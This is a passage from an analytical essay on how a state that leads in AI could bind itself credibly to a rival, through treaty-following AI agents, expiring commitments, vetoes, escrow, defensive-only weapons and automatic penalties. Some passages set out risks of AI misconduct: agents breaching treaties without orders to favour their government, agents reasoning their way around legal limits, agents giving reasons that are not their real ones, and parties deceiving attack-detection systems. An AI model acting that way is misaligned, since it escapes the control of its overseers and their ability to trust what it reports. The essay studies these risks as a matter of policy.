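B might have more confidence in a text that it had helped to write. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, extend the idea to states. Their agents would carry out a government's instructions unless an action would breach a particular treaty. They describe one way this could work:

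1. Before accepting a goal or taking an action, the agent looks for anything in it that the treaty might prohibit.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works out the plausible readings.
3. If the text leaves doubt, it consults other international law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach, and compares this with the legal risk that the parties have agreed to accept.
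5. It either goes ahead or refuses, and may suggest a lawful alternative.

Without treaty-following agents, even a well-meaning government might struggle to make its promises credible. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, and they may fear prosecution. As Maas and Olasunkanmi point out, an AI agent that cared only about its government's interests would do none of this. It might even break a treaty without orders because it judged that the breach would help its government, and other governments could not tell whether anyone had told it to. With treaty-following agents, A's next president could change almost everything the AI works for, but could not use it to violate the treaty.

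The scheme assumes that an AI agent can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse, which *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies as a technical gap. Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss several ways this could go wrong. A clever agent might argue that treaties bind states and that it is not a state, so the drafters would have to name the systems the treaty covers. Training that rewards agreeable answers might also lead each side's agents to read the treaty in that side's favour.

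The reasons an agent gives may not be its real ones. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, AI models correctly described how to identify customary international law, but had reached their answers through a general search that included unsuitable sources. A and B could ignore the explanations and test the agents on many cases until both sides accepted the results. That would be harder with a team of agents, where each might correctly judge its own task lawful even if the tasks together amounted to a breach.

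### Commitments that expire

As Patell and Guest note, A's commitment need not last forever if B expects to catch up. A time limit also makes the commitment easier for A to accept and reduces the damage from a badly designed one.

Suppose that B would lose 100 if A exploited it and 20 if it went to war. If nothing restrains A, the chance of exploitation is 26 percent, so B expects to lose 26 by waiting and attacks now. Now suppose A binds itself completely for ten years, and B has an even chance of catching up by then. B waits, because it may never need to fight. But if B is still behind as the ten years run out, and is no surer of A's aims, it again expects to lose 26 by waiting. If it would lose 30 in a war by then, it doesn't attack. If it would lose only 22, it attacks just before the commitment expires. In that case, the commitment has halved the chance of war but has also created a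 date on which war is most likely.

A would be preparing for that date too. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how states might end a treaty that restricts AI development. Companies confident that the parties would not renew it could spend the last months preparing for faster work, and lobbyists would know exactly when to press governments. Under a pledge of restraint, B might see similar preparations as evidence that A was about to exploit it.

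Arms treaties have ended in different ways. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships for at least 14 years, and any party could end it then or later by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the others knew two years ahead when the limits would lapse. The United States and Russia extended New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in 2021, shortly before it would have expired. Russia suspended its participation two years later, and the treaty has since lapsed.

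A treaty without an expiry date can still be a short commitment. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had unlimited duration, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. In practice, each side could count on the other's restraint for only six months. The United States left in 2002.

For a treaty limiting AI, Finke recommends four months' notice, because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. The parties could then respond in time if a country outside the treaty started building one. Four months might be dangerous for a pledge of restraint, since B could attack in that time but probably could not catch up. A could instead make a commitment that ended only ten years after A announced its withdrawal. B would then have time to build defences or negotiate, but if it had little hope of doing either,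 the announcement would start another countdown.

The commitment could also end when B caught up, rather than on a fixed date. But B might hide its progress to keep A bound, and A might exaggerate B's progress to get free. Finke warns of similar manipulation in AI treaties. Companies might meet a condition's terms without reducing the danger, or someone who wanted the limits to continue might stage AI accidents. Under Finke's proposal, the restrictions would last five years while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to relax them. If the parties could not agree on its conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

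### Who may change the rules

A could promise to change its rule of conduct only if B agreed. This veto would be close to ideal for B, which would refuse changes that made A more dangerous to it and accept those that made A less dangerous, as in the 0.12 example. But B could also refuse changes that would not harm it, or demand something in return for its consent. Under international law, the parties to a treaty can normally end it at any time if all of them consent. If there is no other exit, one party can block the ending, so the treaty may, as Finke notes, continue after it has served its purpose.

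A veto can become a lock in practice, especially if many parties hold one. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, every state had to approve an amendment. Congress twice asked for the power to tax imports, but Rhode Island blocked the first attempt and New York the second. As in Cyprus, people who could not change the rules lawfully bypassed them. The drafters of the 1787 Constitution declared that it would take effect once nine states had ratified it, and only among those that did.

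A supermajority might be a better compromise. Suppose ten parties are each 80 percent likely to support a good change. The change has an 11 percent chance of passing if all ten must agree, but an 88 percent chance if seven votes are enough. A bad change that each party is 30 percent likely to support would get seven votes about 1 percent of the time. These figures assume that the parties decide independently. If they vote as two blocs of five, seven votes require support from both blocs, so each bloc has a veto. And if A and B are the only parties, any rule stricter than letting one of them decide alone requires both to agree.

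In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman compares his plan for joint audits and supermajority approval of military and police AI to election supervision, where a referee from a single party would have little credibility. He cites the US Federal Election Commission, on which both main parties have seats. But this way of sharing power can lead to deadlock, because no party may hold more than three of the commission's six seats and most important decisions need four votes.

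Shulman would like AI oversight to reflect several countries as well as several factions, so B's auditors might have a place in it. Those auditors would have to test the systems on constitutional crises as well as obvious coups. In some Latin American crises, the president, congress and the supreme court have taken opposing sides, and the army has decided who won. An AI system that refuses illegal orders would need a way to tell whose orders were legal in such a crisis.

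*AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that can be changed only through endorsed processes such as voting. If A built one, B would no longer have to fear a coup in A or an engineer secretly retraining A's systems, but it would still have to live with what A's voters decided.

Suppose, again with numbers that are not from the source, that a harmless A has a 15 percent chance of turning harmful through a coup or tampering and a 5 percent chance of doing so through an election. Suppose too that a harmful A could improve only through elections. Blocking coups and tampering then lowers the danger from 0.26 to 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.12, or 0.155, and B waits. If the two chances are swapped, blocking coups and tampering lowers the danger only to 0.225, and B attacks.

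In a dictatorship, the best hope of improvement may be an uprising or a split in the ruling party. An institution that closed those routes would reduce q as well as p. If q fell from 0.6 to 0.2 and p from 0.2 to 0.05, the danger would rise to 0.275. So B should want to know which routes to change would remain open and who would control them.

Somebody also has to decide what the rules mean in cases their drafters did not foresee. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that a treaty could set up a tribunal to do this, which could rule on hypothetical cases before real ones arose. The agents would then follow a growing body of decisions rather than a single text written at one time. The tribunal might stray so far from what the parties intended that they withdraw. A veto could also disable it. The World Trade Organization's members must all agree on appointments to its Appellate Body, and the United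 States blocked them, which left the body unable to hear new appeals from December 2019.

A could also change who may order an attack. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, so that one person's change of heart would be less dangerous. Depending on its wording, though, such a rule might not cover a first strike by AI-run weapons, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. The War Powers Consultation Act, a bill from 2014, defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

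### Removing the means or the motive

The most drastic proposals change what A can do, or what A would lose by doing it, rather than A's values. Patell and Guest discuss three such proposals and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept any of them today.

In an escrow arrangement, A deposits something valuable with a third party and loses it if it exploits B. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) includes escrow as one way AI agents might make commitments to one another. Between states, escrow might fail even if the deposit is worth V_D, A's gain from exploitation, because A could wait until it had its deposit back and then exploit B. Patell and Guest suggest that A could instead keep a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host would seize or destroy the chips if A broke its promise, and A would never need to bring them home.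 But the host would then have leverage over A and might seize the chips without good cause.

Choosing the size of the deposit would also be hard, because AI may make A so rich that a sum it could barely afford today becomes trivial. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as A's economy grows, or using historical artefacts, which AI can't make more plentiful. Once dominant, A might also take the deposit back by force. If the third party was ready to destroy the deposit at the first sign of an attack on B, A would have to strike B and the third party at the same time.

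A's second option is to build weapons that cannot strike first because they would fire only after detecting an attack. The engineer Eric Drexler called such weapons *active shields*. Nuclear powers already put locks on some warheads to prevent unauthorised use, but those locks don't restrain the governments themselves.

An active shield has to recognise an attack, so both sides would have reason to deceive it. A might fake an attack to free the weapon for a first strike, while B might conceal a real attack to keep A's defences locked. In negotiations, each would push for a test that it secretly knew how to fool. A simpler design would track only the missile's location and disable it whenever it entered B's airspace. But A could not then use the missile to retaliate against B's territory, and might lose some of its power to deter an attack.

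B would also need evidence that A had few ordinary weapons. If A had many, a purely defensive shield could make B less safe, because A could attack and then use the shield to block B's retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the ABM Treaty partly because of this danger.

Finally, A could accept an automatic penalty. In Patell and Guest's toy example, a switch cuts the power to A's military data centres if A strikes first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a loose precedent. Any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China disputed the move's validity.

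A penalty that automatically disables A's military would tempt B to fake the evidence that triggers it. A could ask for an override in case of error, but a dominant A might use the override to escape the penalty. A might also build new weapons systems without the switch that disables them. Building such systems could also trigger the penalty, but then a false report of a secret project would be enough to disable A's forces.

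### Objections to narrow commitments

A rule of conduct works as in the 0.12 example only if A's goals can change while the rule stays the same. In an AI system, the goals and the rule may not be separate. Training the system for a new purpose might weaken the rule, and protecting the rule might make everything else harder to change. With g at 0.3 and p at 0.2, a rule of conduct is better for B than no commitment only if q stays above about 13 percent.

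A government's goals and conduct are hard to separate too. Suppose A wants one of B's provinces and promises never to invade. A might still use its economic power to demand the province. A could also promise not to make threats, but B might give way anyway because it knew how strong A was. Fearon's declining state likewise fears having to give way to a stronger rival. A broader promise would remove more of this fear. But as it expanded to cover trade, alliances and influence, it would come closer to fixing A's whole foreign policy and leave less room for that policy to improve.

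The ability to make binding commitments also gives rivals something to extort. B could threaten a preventive attack unless A permanently bound its AI systems not to help one of B's neighbours defend itself. If A could not bind itself, B would gain little from demanding such a promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI's ability to make commitments could enable extortion and brinkmanship, and leave people with no recourse when the stakes are high.

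Patell and Guest recommend looking for mechanisms that suit reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty, but are of little use for other demands. A missile that cannot enter B's airspace is a good example. Treaty-following AI fits less well because its designers intend it to work with treaties on almost any subject. International law treats a treaty as void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat of force, so A's AI agents could refuse to follow such a treaty. But A could then escape an ordinary treaty by persuading its agents that B had coerced A into signing.

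Even a treaty that both governments freely accept can lock in a bad principle. Maas and Olasunkanmi mention that states might agree to stop their AI agents from supporting coups against one another's governments, whether or not those governments were elected. Two dictatorships could gladly sign such a treaty because each would have less to fear from the other, but their subjects would lose a possible source of help in removing them. A neighbouring democracy that had been waiting for one of the dictatorships to fall would have less reason to wait.
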